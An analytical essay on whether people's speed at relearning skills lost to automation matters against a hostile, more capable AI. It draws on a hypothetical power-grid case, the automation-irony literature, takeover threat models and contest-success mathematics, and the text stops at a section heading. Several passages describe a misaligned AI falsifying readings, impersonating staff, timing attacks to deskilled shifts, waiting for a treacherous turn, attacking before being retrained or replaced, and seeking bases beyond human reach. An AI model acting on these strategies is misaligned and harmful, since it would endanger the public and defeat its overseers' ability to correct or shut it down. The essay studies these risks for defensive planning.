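# Does the speed at which humans can relearn lost skills matter against a far more capable AI?

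## The question and the terms it uses

People and institutions that hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) lose some of the skill to do that work themselves and need time to regain it. When the machine merely breaks down, a slow recovery does more harm than a fast one. The problem is harder when an AI system is an opponent that can act while people are still relearning. If that system is far more capable than they are, recovering faster may not make any difference.

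Suppose an AI system has run dispatch at a regional power company for eight years, matching minute by minute what power stations generate to what customers use. The control room staff approve its schedules but no longer know how to write them, and half of them joined after the AI took over. Then the company has to cut the system off, and the staff must match supply to demand with telephones, spreadsheets and whatever they remember. Meanwhile, an AI system works against them by falsifying meter readings, locking engineers out of substations and phoning plant operators with plausible instructions in the shift manager's voice.

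The case is hypothetical. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy was still funding research on AI that helps human operators run the grid, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. But grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the American policy research institute RAND, describes a grid that works by the second, much faster than people can respond. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A crew that had to take over from such a system would have no usable account of how it did the job.

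The staff's loss of a skill through lack of practice, after a machine took over the task, is called *deskilling*. The company's *fallback capacity* is what the staff can do that same morning without the AI they normally rely on. Perhaps they can keep hospitals and water pumps running and cut power to everyone else in rotation. The *relearning window* is the time between when they need the old skill and when they can use it well enough again. The system working against them is a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It does not have to be the same system that ran the dispatch.

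Contingency plans can confuse fallback capacity with relearning, since both appear as "staff will take over". Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separate the two with a small calculation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). They assume that a task needs one unit of capability, that a tenth of existing capability fades each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the disruption begins. An organisation that starts with exactly one unit has 0.90 at its second decision, then 0.81, then 0.729. To get through all four decisions, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372 units. The loss rate is made up, and the requirement shrinks if working by hand during the emergency restores skill. But training that starts with the emergency cannot improve decisions made before the training takes effect.

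The length of the window also varies. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), recovery takes 28 time units when people keep a fair amount of their ability to relearn, and almost 78 when an institution has lost nearly all of it. Switching the AI off does not by itself speed up recovery. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, says that an organisation that removes one may find it lacks skilled staff, the unwritten knowledge they carried, and confidence in human judgement.

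### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the power company's predicament more than forty years ago in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She looked at process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator who steps in may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target. Operators readily recall knowledge of the plant only if they use it often. They also need time to get a feel for the plant's present state, and manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do so. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. The central irony is that better automation gives operators less practice and so leaves them less prepared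 to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. In the invented control room, those later operators are the half of the staff who joined after the changeover.

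Economists have since analysed this irony as a problem of incentives. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat keeping workers engaged as an investment that reduces output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. A more reliable AI reduces both the need for that skill and the opportunities to practise it. Gan and Gan reach a similar result for organisations that use an automated checker to catch errors. In their simulation, moving from the weakest checker to the strongest raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works. At the moment the checker fails, the organisation with the strong checker catches 21.5 percent of errors and the one with the weak checker catches 75 percent. After ten periods of rebuilding, the gap falls to about six percentage points. The simulated managers foresee the skill loss and bear the full cost of every mistake,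 but they still keep little skill in reserve because that is cheaper on average.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's point to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. They argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the judgement that supervision needs. Simulated firms cannot show how far skills fall in practice, so this has to be measured.

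### Being better, winning, and keeping control

Discussions of hostile AI often conflate three different things: doing a job better than people, defeating them when they resist, and holding on to power afterward. The dispatch AI in the example did the first for eight years, outperforming the staff, and the company was glad of it.

The strongest term in use is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, that would allow an AI "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). Its holder could take control and keep it against all opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the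 year 1000 might not be enough today. The lead an AI needs therefore depends partly on what its opponents can do, including what they can do without AI.

Sotala distinguishes general superiority over humans from the ability to defeat them. An AI would only have to beat people at the few things a takeover requires, and Sotala discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. How skilled the AI must be depends on the defences it faces. Great damage does not require superhuman intelligence, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, *major strategic advantage*, for an AI that could cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, whether or not it could rule afterwards. Conversely, an AI could exceed people at most desk work and still lack the access or the physical means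 to defeat them. This second possibility is easier to forget, because test scores measure general superiority and are a poor measure of the ability to win.

To stay in control, an AI would need electricity for its data centres and a way to replace worn-out turbines and transformers. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems and machinery that could maintain and reproduce themselves if every human died. That would take chip factories, power plants, mines, and robots to run and repair them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would fail too. An AI that takes over before then therefore has to keep managing people who know the physical infrastructure it depends on.

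The corresponding term for humans is *loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its whole scheme on the distinction between these two cases. Costly cases call for a response plan, while impossible ones call for preparation that keeps them from becoming impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a city that cannot keep its lights on because an AI disrupted the grid has lost some control, even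 if the AI has not taken control of anything.

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile incidents by the AI's strategic capability and by its *entrenchment*, meaning how deeply the system reaches into infrastructure and institutions, and so how disruptive it would be to switch off. Deskilling makes switching it off more disruptive. If a company would need months to go back to manual dispatch, rather than a day, it has a strong reason to leave a suspect system running.

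### Two durations and one argument

The counterpart to the relearning window is *completion time*, the time a hostile AI needs to make its position irreversible once it begins to act openly. Gruetzemacher describes a phase in which such a delay would give people a chance to respond. In this phase, a highly capable system has just broken free, has no spare infrastructure, and still depends on computers and networks that people can identify.

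Suppose the dispatchers need six weeks to relearn how to run the grid well by hand. If the AI needs a year to reach the point where humans can't stop it, they will be ready with most of the year left. If it needs four days, they will be far too late, even if they relearn twice as fast. If it needs seven weeks, the two times are close. Even then, the dispatchers could finish first and still not win, because running the grid by hand does not by itself stop an AI that is also attacking something else.

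Human relearning time and the AI's completion time need not start together. A company that cuts off a suspect system as a precaution begins relearning before any open attack, whereas one that trusts falsified readings for a month begins late. Secret preparation does not count towards completion time, so an AI could finish most of the work before its first open act. Each side can also try to slow the other. The AI might corrupt the simulators that dispatchers use to retrain, and a strong fallback capacity might prevent a blackout that the AI's plan relied on.

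The *either-or argument* is that the speed of relearning does not matter. If an AI is strong enough to exploit the relearning window, the period before people regain their lost skills, it would win even if they had kept those skills, so faster relearning would not save them. If the AI is too weak to do that, people have the time they need, and slower relearning would not doom them.

The speed at which humans relearn lost skills could decide the outcome only in the *contested range*, the capability levels at which neither humans nor the AI are nearly certain to prevail. Determining whether that range is wide, narrow or practically empty takes both logic and evidence.

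### What depends on the answer

Drills, manuals and retained experts cost money every year, and some industries already pay for them. US rules, as Gan and Gan recount them, require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised duty before returning. Equipment failures and human error are enough to justify such rules, and the either-or argument doesn't change that. But it would remove the case for paying extra as protection against a hostile AI. If the argument is right, the extra money should go to preventing or containing such an AI. Otherwise, shortening the relearning window by three weeks could be worth paying for even if that protection were the only benefit.

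Guarding against an opponent takes a noticeably larger reserve of human skill than guarding against ordinary breakdowns, because an opponent can choose when to strike. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average over its whole history, but 78.5 percent at the start of an interruption that follows a long period without one. A manager who plans for the average will think the reserve is adequate. Guaranteeing that people catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails adds about 15 percent to that organisation's costs, and nothing to the costs of organisations with weaker checkers. Gan and Gan do not model an AI that picks which errors to plant, so a real adversary could require an even larger reserve or defeat it altogether.

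Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can also help before anyone has relearned anything. Officials who know that society can survive an emergency shutdown of its infrastructure are more likely to order one in time, and an AI considering a takeover would have to take that into account. This argument is based on incentives, and no real incident supports it. If it is right, manual dispatch could be useful partly because it makes a shutdown a practical option, whether or not the dispatchers could outpace the AI.

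## The argument that relearning speed cannot matter

The either-or argument is a dilemma, and it is short enough to write out in full:

1. A hostile AI either is capable enough to exploit the relearning window or is not.
2. If it is, it would also defeat people who had never lost their skills.
3. If it is not, people recover in time, however slowly they relearn.
4. Therefore the speed of relearning never changes who wins.

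Nobody can dispute the first premise, and the conclusion follows from the three premises together, but the second premise does not hold for every possible AI. Imagine an AI that would lose to the power company's dispatchers if they still knew their job, but beats them because they need six weeks to relearn it. That AI can exploit the delay even though it is not unbeatable. Someone could repair the argument by starting from "every hostile AI either wins regardless or cannot exploit the delay", but that is not a truism and needs evidence. The everyday form of the argument (strong AIs win anyway, weak ones leave time, so speed never matters) is valid only if no capability level lies between winning regardless and being unable to exploit the delay.

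The outcome of a real contest is uncertain, so the benefit of quick relearning is better expressed as the difference between people's chance of prevailing if they relearn quickly and their chance if they relearn slowly. This difference varies with the AI's capability. The overall benefit is the difference at each capability level, multiplied by the probability of facing a hostile AI of that level, summed over all levels. For example, if there is a one-in-ten probability that the AI falls in the contested range, and quick relearning there raises people's chance from 35 to 60 percent, it adds 2.5 percentage points to their overall chance, even if it makes no difference anywhere else. These numbers are invented, but they show that relearning speed can matter even if it affects people's chances only within a narrow range of AI capability.

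The disagreement also depends on how long AI systems stay in that range. One commenter on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case against superintelligence, considered a scenario in which AI stays near human level for three years before anything obviously superintelligent appears. The commenter thought this would make takeover much harder to analyse and about three times less likely.

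### Why a strong AI might win anyway

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI far better than people at research, planning and persuasion could improve its own design, break into computers around the world, manipulate people, amass money and invent weapons that are cheap and quick to build. Because it would also plan better than its opponents, it would avoid any takeover attempt that they could detect and stop. Even dispatchers who had kept all their skills would be unable to stop such an AI.

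Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a blunt version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", takes up several doubts, listed in the online *Resources for Chapter 6*, including whether a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. In another supplement to the book, *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that once humanity faces a rogue superintelligence, it has "essentially already lost". They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, they argue, any more than primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids travelled a tenth of the distance to the moon. They use this comparison to explain why clear warnings may never come. If the comparison is right, it also suggests that AI systems pass quickly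 through a narrow range of ability in which humans could still compete with them, though an analogy cannot show how narrow that range is.

Many people who disagree with the book's forecast accept its view of the contest. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sorted published expert statements into schools of thought. They report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think people could not control one that they had failed to align (give the aims they intended). Those who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world share this view, and differ mainly in hoping that someone will solve alignment in time. Another school expects AI to take over much human work without ever allowing one party to prevail over all others. Amadori and colleagues selected statements rather than polling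 a sample, so "virtually all" is their interpretation of the debate. Their finding also covers only superintelligence, not an AI that is merely better than people at hacking.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat people by numbers, without being superintelligent. He uses rough figures from Cotra's work on the computing power AI requires. Training the first AI that can do what a skilled remote worker does would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. So whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run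 more copies on each machine. Karnofsky thinks that if they all worked together against people, civilisation would be in serious trouble, even if no copy was cleverer than a good engineer.

This lowers the level at which an AI wins regardless, which supports the either-or argument. But in Karnofsky's scenario, people could still stop the AIs at one stage. While most of the copies run at a few large server sites, people who recognise the threat could attack or disconnect those sites and drastically reduce the AIs' numbers. The AIs therefore need a base that people can't shut down. Human allies might rent one for them, or the AIs might use a company's own servers while appearing to work normally. Karnofsky adds that people who begin switching AIs off might struggle to get any value from the servers and robots those AIs ran, which would help the hostile side outproduce them. Even this argument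 for human defeat therefore depends at one point on fallback capacity, meaning how well people manage without AI.

### Why a weak AI might leave time

An AI that cannot make its gains permanent can still cause a blackout. If grid dispatchers relearn their lost skills slowly, the blackout lasts longer and more people suffer, but the AI is no closer to ruling people. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster that gives people a chance to react would almost certainly come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence.

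The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that any AI, or any united group of AIs, is likely to take over by force, at least while people are still in charge. Wealth, national power and company revenue are all unevenly distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80 percent of any of them. Barnett expects power to be similarly divided among AI systems, because different developers will train them differently and even copies of one model may each want things for themselves. Their ability to act together should also grow gradually, giving people time to notice. Barnett also argues that an AI able to conquer the world might not want to, since war is more wasteful and risky than trade or compromise, and an AI would have little reason to remove an opponent too weak to threaten it. Barnett's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic takeover within fifty years was about 10 percent.

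Critics replied that biological species are also a fair comparison, and one species has come to dominate the rest. They added that people remain a threat to any AI as long as they can build new AIs with different goals, and that the losses from a war on Earth might be negligible to an AI that could gain the resources of a solar system.

Even if Barnett is right, that does little to support the either-or argument. Few AIs would then win regardless of what humans did, but the others could still be dangerous. A few weeks might matter against a hostile AI that has rivals and an uncertain chance of success.

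The claim that weak AIs leave time also assumes that people face them one at a time. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes AI systems that never coordinate and could not win alone. One escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and later another does the same elsewhere. People may regain full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they have much less chance if it comes within days. Carlsmith varies the time between escapes, but varying the time people need to recover has the same effect. If an AI escapes every six months, a society that recovers in two months meets each escape at full strength, while a society that needs eight months is still weakened by the first when the second happens and falls further behind with the third.

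### Mickens's two kinds of attacker

A well-known joke in computer security has the same structure. In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) complains that security researchers imagine exotic attackers while ordinary people still have no good way to choose passwords. Mickens says everyone faces either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or someone who is not the Mossad. A good password and some caution will probably be enough against ordinary attackers, but nothing will work against the Mossad, and Mickens jokingly suggests magical amulets or moving into a submarine.

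This is sound advice for someone with an email account, who can't outspend an intelligence service and would do better to pick a stronger password. It applies poorly to a power company facing a hostile AI. Mickens considers only whether the attacker gets in, but an organisation that restores its systems in a day is much better off than one that needs two months. An agency that could break into any account also lacks the resources to break into every account, so a defence it could beat may still lead it to choose another target. And Mickens treats the Mossad's abilities as fixed, whereas an AI system could start as an ordinary threat and pass through every level before becoming unstoppable. Even Mickens's own table of threats has a middle column for organised criminals, against whom users need to avoid clicking on suspicious advertisements as well as choose a strong password.

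### What it takes to exploit a delay

"Capable enough to exploit the delay" can mean three things. The AI might notice that people have lost a skill, which takes little more than access to staff rosters and training records. The power company's dispatch system would have had both for years. The AI might also time an attack for a night when everyone on shift had joined after the changeover. Or it might be able to defeat the dispatchers even after they had recovered the skill. An AI could be very good at noticing and timing and still be far from able to beat a prepared opponent. The either-or argument depends on the assumption that an AI able to time an attack could also win without the timing.

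A defender of the argument could answer that good timing gives the AI only a temporary advantage, because the blackout ends when the dispatchers relearn their job. To keep what it has gained, the AI must make its position irreversible before then, and an AI that can take over a society in six weeks could probably take over without a blackout.

This answer is convincing for a whole takeover but less so for a single step of it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need a base beyond human reach. Setting one up might take a few weeks in which nobody examines network traffic because half the region has no electricity. If dispatchers restore steady power within days, investigators can still find the AI copies and shut them down, but if it takes two months, the copies may already be out of reach. An AI could therefore need the delay for this step even if it could manage the rest of the takeover without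 it.

### Uneven abilities

The either-or argument also assumes that capability has a single scale with a threshold. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* finds no discrete threshold for superintelligence at which a one-week lead would give the United States or China supremacy over the other, and argues that the gap between their capabilities is what counts. People's own skills are part of each side's capabilities, so they affect that gap.

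The gap also differs from one task to another, so the same AI can be in the contested range for one human skill and far beyond it for another. An interview on AI and nuclear war by Luisa Rodriguez contrasts command bunkers 700 metres underground, which AI-guided strikes could not reach, with the exposed digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons. An AI could overwhelm the networks but do nothing to the bunkers. Similarly, an AI might be far better than people at breaking into control systems but unable to repair a transformer. Manual dispatch would be valuable against that AI, since people could keep the grid running with equipment it cannot reach. But it would do little to stop an AI that planned to release a pathogen, where the speed at which people relearned how to trace infections might matter more.

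But an AI with uneven abilities can attack where it is strongest, since it needs only one route and defenders have to guard them all. An AI that is good enough at research can also work on its own weaknesses, so the unevenness may not last.

Keeping power is harder than striking once, though, because an AI still needs people until it is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Its weakest essential ability limits how soon it can do without them. If that ability depends on factories and robots that do not yet exist, there may be a delay of months or years even if the AI does brilliant research. The length of the delay is an empirical question that the concept of superintelligence doesn't settle.

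### An AI that is unsure of winning

The relearning window could also matter while an AI is still deciding whether to attack. Carlsmith analyzes this decision by comparing the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Which one the AI prefers depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how much the AI values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with the alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee with an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. She might still decide against it because she likes her job, objects to theft, dreads getting caught or doesn't want to spend the rest of her life on the run.

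In a simple version of the calculation, an AI that maximises expected value attacks when its chance of success is greater than (N − F) / (S − F), where S is the value to the AI of succeeding, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, F is the value of failing, and N is the value of not trying. If success is worth 100, failure −100 and not trying 40, the threshold is 140/200, or 70 percent. Suppose the AI would have a 75 percent chance of winning if people relearned slowly and a 60 percent chance if they relearned quickly. It would then attack only if relearning were slow, so quick relearning would prevent a war that people would probably have lost.

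The same formula shows when deterrence fails. When success is practically certain, the badness of failure hardly matters, and the AI attacks if it even slightly prefers ruling the world to its best alternative. Carlsmith calls this "easy" power-seeking and argues that classic writers on AI risk concentrated on it because they had in mind a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. Deterrence also fails if not trying is as bad for the AI as failing, perhaps because its developers are about to delete it. The threshold then falls to zero, and any chance of success is worth taking. Finally, people's ability to recover quickly cannot deter an AI that does not know about it or does not believe it.

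Between these extremes, uncertainty can matter a great deal. Rodriguez's interview describes even a 95 percent effective nuclear first strike as a massive gamble for the country that launches it. An AI has no cities to lose, but it could lose its servers and every later opportunity.

A visible weakness could also prompt several AIs to seek power at once. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster might make power-seeking more attractive to many AIs at the same time, even if they had no contact with each other. One AI's open attempt could have the same effect, since the others might expect a share of the gains or fear being worse off if it were caught. A society that has just switched off its dispatch system and will need months to replace it is similarly vulnerable, and the longer relearning takes, the more AIs have a chance to act.

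### Waiting and what it costs

A sufficiently patient AI could wait until it was almost certain to win. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. It would have little reason to attack with a 75 percent chance of winning if waiting a few more years would raise that to 99 percent. If every hostile AI reasoned this way, none would attack from within the contested range. This is the best defence of the either-or argument, because it allows for intermediate capability levels and still supports the conclusion that relearning speed cannot matter.

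However, this argument assumes that the AI loses little by waiting. *Preparing for a warning shot* observes that developers now retrain and replace their models frequently. A model that expects them to change its aims before it is capable of a takeover might make a clumsy or partial attempt while it still can. People might also discover the AI's plans, or a rival AI might act first. Progress in alignment might also give people trustworthy AI systems of equal strength, ending the hostile AI's lead. Barnett, who rejects most arguments for a violent takeover, accepted that there is a real problem with AIs that expect to be replaced soon, because they may not be willing to wait for a slow, peaceful transfer of power.

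Suppose an AI is certain to win if it survives another two years without being discovered or replaced. Its chance of lasting that long is about 79 percent if the risk of either is 1 percent a month, and about 29 percent if the risk is 5 percent a month. An AI with a 60 percent chance of winning today would do better to wait at the lower risk and to attack at the higher one. The figures are invented and treat replacement as no better for the AI than a failed attack, but they show how much the case for waiting depends on the monthly risk.

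Relearning speed affects this calculation by changing the AI's chance of winning today. If quick recovery cut that chance from 60 to 20 percent, the AI would prefer to wait even at the higher risk. People would gain two years in which to find it or replace it, but if they did neither, they would face a stronger opponent at the end. Because of deskilling, each year of waiting would also leave fewer people who remember the manual job, so the AI's odds could rise even if it didn't improve at all.

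Being replaced may also be less of a loss to an AI than it seems. An AI that expects its successor to share its goals can leave the takeover to the successor. Carlsmith thinks copies of the same model are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, though each copy might want power for itself. He also expects some similarity in alignment to persist between generations of models. Waiting would be riskier for the AI if developers substantially changed their training methods.

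An AI could also attack too early because it misjudges its chances, just as people start wars that they would have done better to postpone. The AIs that attack first will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances, so people may well face an opponent they can beat. Winning would not end the danger, because a more capable AI could follow. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that governments would use the intervening time well. They point out that research that makes viruses more dangerous largely continued around the world even after COVID-19, when a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause. If they are right, fast relearning might decide the first conflict but not the last. It could decide both if the first conflict persuaded governments to stop building more capable systems.

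### AI systems on the human side

People may have aligned AIs to help them against a hostile one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is named after a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. Christiano applies the idea loosely to AI. People with equally capable aligned AIs could copy whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence, so each side would roughly keep its initial share.

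In this picture, the dispatchers' memory hardly matters. Another AI takes over dispatch, others hunt for the attacker, and the result depends on which side has more computing power and other resources. The either-or argument would then be right, but not because the opponent is unbeatable. *The Polarity Problem* reaches a compatible conclusion. It compares a single superintelligence that has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with a world of many superintelligences, 10 percent of which are aligned. It judges humanity's chances better in the second case, because people have at least some powerful advocates and can join coalitions, as small states do.

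Critics of Christiano's assumption reply that a hostile AI can exploit human mistakes, while an AI that defers to people may have to go along with them. They add that people may be unable to authorise a strategy they do not understand. Christiano answers that an aligned AI need not follow narrow instructions. It could gather flexible influence on people's behalf and leave them in control of how to use it. This requires AIs that people have good reason to trust.

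A replacement AI is hardest to trust just when people need to start relearning. The power company has cut off its dispatch system because it suspects sabotage. A replacement from the same developer, or one trained in a similar way, may have the same fault. Carlsmith warns that when people need several powerful AIs to restrain another, they become vulnerable to all of them acting together. The company can connect the replacement at once without knowing whether it is safe, or run the grid by hand while engineers check it. If a trustworthy replacement is ready in two days, the staff only have to be able to run the grid for those two days. If the checks take four months, whether the company can wait for them depends on how soon the staff can do the job themselves.

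## Mathematical models of human recovery racing AI growth

While the power company's staff relearn their job, the AI they may have to resist can grow stronger, so the outcome depends on which side changes faster. Economists have a standard way to calculate two opponents' chances of winning from their strengths. Two papers from 2026 use equations to describe how people lose and regain skill when they work with AI. None of this work deals with a hostile AI, so the calculations that apply it to one are illustrations, and most of their inputs are assumptions.

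### From strength to a chance of winning

A *contest success function* is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what both sides put into a contest. The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known one in 1980 to study firms that lobby a government for a monopoly or some other privilege. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that wars, lawsuits, strikes and even rivalries between siblings have the same structure. If people have strength h and a hostile AI has strength a, people's chance of prevailing is

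P = hᵐ / (hᵐ + aᵐ)

Strength here means everything that helps a side win, including skill, equipment, numbers and access. The exponent m sets how much an advantage in strength affects the result. When m is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) describe another way to derive the formula. Each side makes a number of independent attempts that grows with its effort, and the best single attempt wins. This reasonably describes many AI copies and a smaller number of human experts all searching for the one weakness that settles a conflict.

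People's odds of winning, P/(1 − P), equal (h/a)ᵐ, so doubling h always multiplies the odds by 2ᵐ. The resulting change in P depends on its starting value. A small proportional gain in h raises the logarithm of the odds by m times that gain, which raises P by about mP(1 − P) times the gain. This effect is largest when P is one half, so the same small percentage improvement in h helps most when the two sides are equal.

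When m = 2 and the two sides are equally strong, doubling h raises people's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If the AI is ten times stronger, doubling h raises it only from 1 to 3.8 percent, even though the odds still increase fourfold. A gain of about three percentage points is still worth having if the alternative is permanent defeat, but planners would have to weigh an extra drill for dispatchers against other measures that might add as much.

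Doubling is also a generous assumption, because manual skill is only one part of people's strength. If it makes up a fifth of the total and half of it has faded, full recovery raises h from 0.9 to 1, or by 11 percent. At parity that adds about five percentage points, and against an AI ten times stronger it adds about 0.2 points.

A percentage gain in strength helps people most at parity, but a skill that adds a fixed amount of strength helps most when they are somewhat behind. With m = 2, Hirshleifer's formula for the turning point of the curve places that point at 58 percent of the AI's strength, where people have a 25 percent chance of winning.

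### How much superiority decides

Jia and Skaperdas treat m as a measure of noise. Luck dominates when m is low, but as m rises the stronger side comes to win nearly always. A 90 percent chance of winning is a convenient threshold for "nearly certain." With m = 2, a side reaches that threshold when it is three times as strong as its opponent, so the contested range runs from a 3:1 human lead to a 3:1 AI lead. With m = 1, the range runs from a 9:1 human lead to a 9:1 AI lead. With m = 8, a lead of only 1.3:1 is enough for a 90 percent chance.

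Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that, in the limit, the stronger side is certain to win. The contested range then shrinks to a single point, which is close to what the either-or argument assumes. Hirshleifer treats Frederick Lanchester's equations, published during the First World War to describe armies wearing each other down, as an example of this limit. But Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, objects that these equations only approximate a random process, and that the approximation works well for large and unevenly matched armies. When the sides are nearly equal, which is where relearning could matter most, chance again affects who wins.

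Relearning can be just as valuable when the range is narrow. For any m, doubling people's strength (h) has the same effect as setting the AI back by one doubling. If the AI's relative strength doubles every four months, doubling people's strength delays every stage of the contest by four months. Suppose a hostile AI is equally likely to strike at any point while it goes from 32 times weaker than people to 32 times stronger, a span of ten doublings. Doubling h then adds about ten percentage points to people's overall chance of winning, both when m is 2 and when m is 8. With the larger m, the benefit is much bigger but falls within a shorter period.

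This weakens the version of the either-or argument that relies on AI passing quickly through a narrow range. The benefit depends on how far relearning sets the AI back relative to the length of the period in which it might strike. An 11 percent gain in human strength sets the AI back by 0.15 of a doubling, which is about 18 days if the AI doubles every four months and 55 days if it doubles every year. The calculation assumes that the AI cannot choose when to strike. If it waited until it was far stronger than people, relearning would not help them.

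Other features of a contest move the range without changing its width. Defenders usually have an advantage, which Jia and Skaperdas represent by multiplying the defender's term in the formula by a constant. With m = 2, a constant of four in people's favour has the same effect as doubling h, so people would have an even chance against an AI twice as strong as they are. Jia and Skaperdas also discuss formulas that allow a draw. A stalemate in which the AI fails to take power and people fail to remove it could be good for people if they use the time well.

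Nobody has measured m for a conflict between people and AI, and economists have little evidence about it even for wars. Hwang used records of 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and others from the Second World War. Other studies of past battles, which Jia and Skaperdas review, connect victory with leadership, morale and surprise as well as troop numbers, although the historians who scored those qualities already knew who had won. Battles between armies of similar soldiers are also a poor guide to a contest in which one side is software. m = 2 is a convenient choice, and any conclusion that holds only for that value deserves little trust.

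### When the difference counts instead of the ratio

The formula also has a rival. Hirshleifer disliked one consequence of using ratios, namely that a side with no strength at all is sure to lose to an opponent with any. The alternative uses the difference between the two strengths:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(a − h)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k plays the same role as m in the ratio formula. In Hwang's example, two soldiers fighting one have the same chance of winning as 2,000 fighting 1,000 under the ratio formula, but the same chance as 1,001 fighting 1,000 under the difference formula.

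In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived both formulas from general conditions. The ratio formula requires that multiplying both strengths by the same number doesn't change the chances of winning, and the difference formula requires that adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. Neither condition is obviously right for a contest between people and AI.

Suppose people and the AI each have a strength of 100. With k = 0.02, the difference formula is as steep at parity as the ratio formula with m = 2, and doubling people's strength raises their chance from 50 to 88 percent. If the AI grows to 1,000 while people stay at 100, their chance falls to about one in 66 million, and doubling their strength raises it only to about one in 9 million. The AI also has a tenfold lead if people have 10 and it has 100, but then their chance is 14 percent, and doubling their strength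 raises it to 17 percent. Even with no strength, people would have a 12 percent chance against an AI with 100.

The difference formula therefore supports the either-or argument more strongly once an AI is far ahead in absolute terms. It also makes relearning less valuable to very weak people, because they keep some chance anyway and doubling their very small strength adds little.

Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula suits an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effect, and that the difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. A conflict with an AI would have features of both, because a substation that people can work by hand is a kind of refuge, but software does not tire. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, consider the randomness behind the difference formula as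 plausible as that behind the ratio formula, depending on the application.

One practical reason to prefer ratios here is that AI capability has no natural unit, and the result of Hirshleifer's difference formula depends on the unit unless k is adjusted to match. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes other difference formulas that can avoid this. The disagreement is also partly about how to measure strength. Jia and Skaperdas note that replacing strength with its logarithm turns one standard formula into the other, so a difference on a logarithmic scale is a ratio on an ordinary one.

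### How long the contested range lasts

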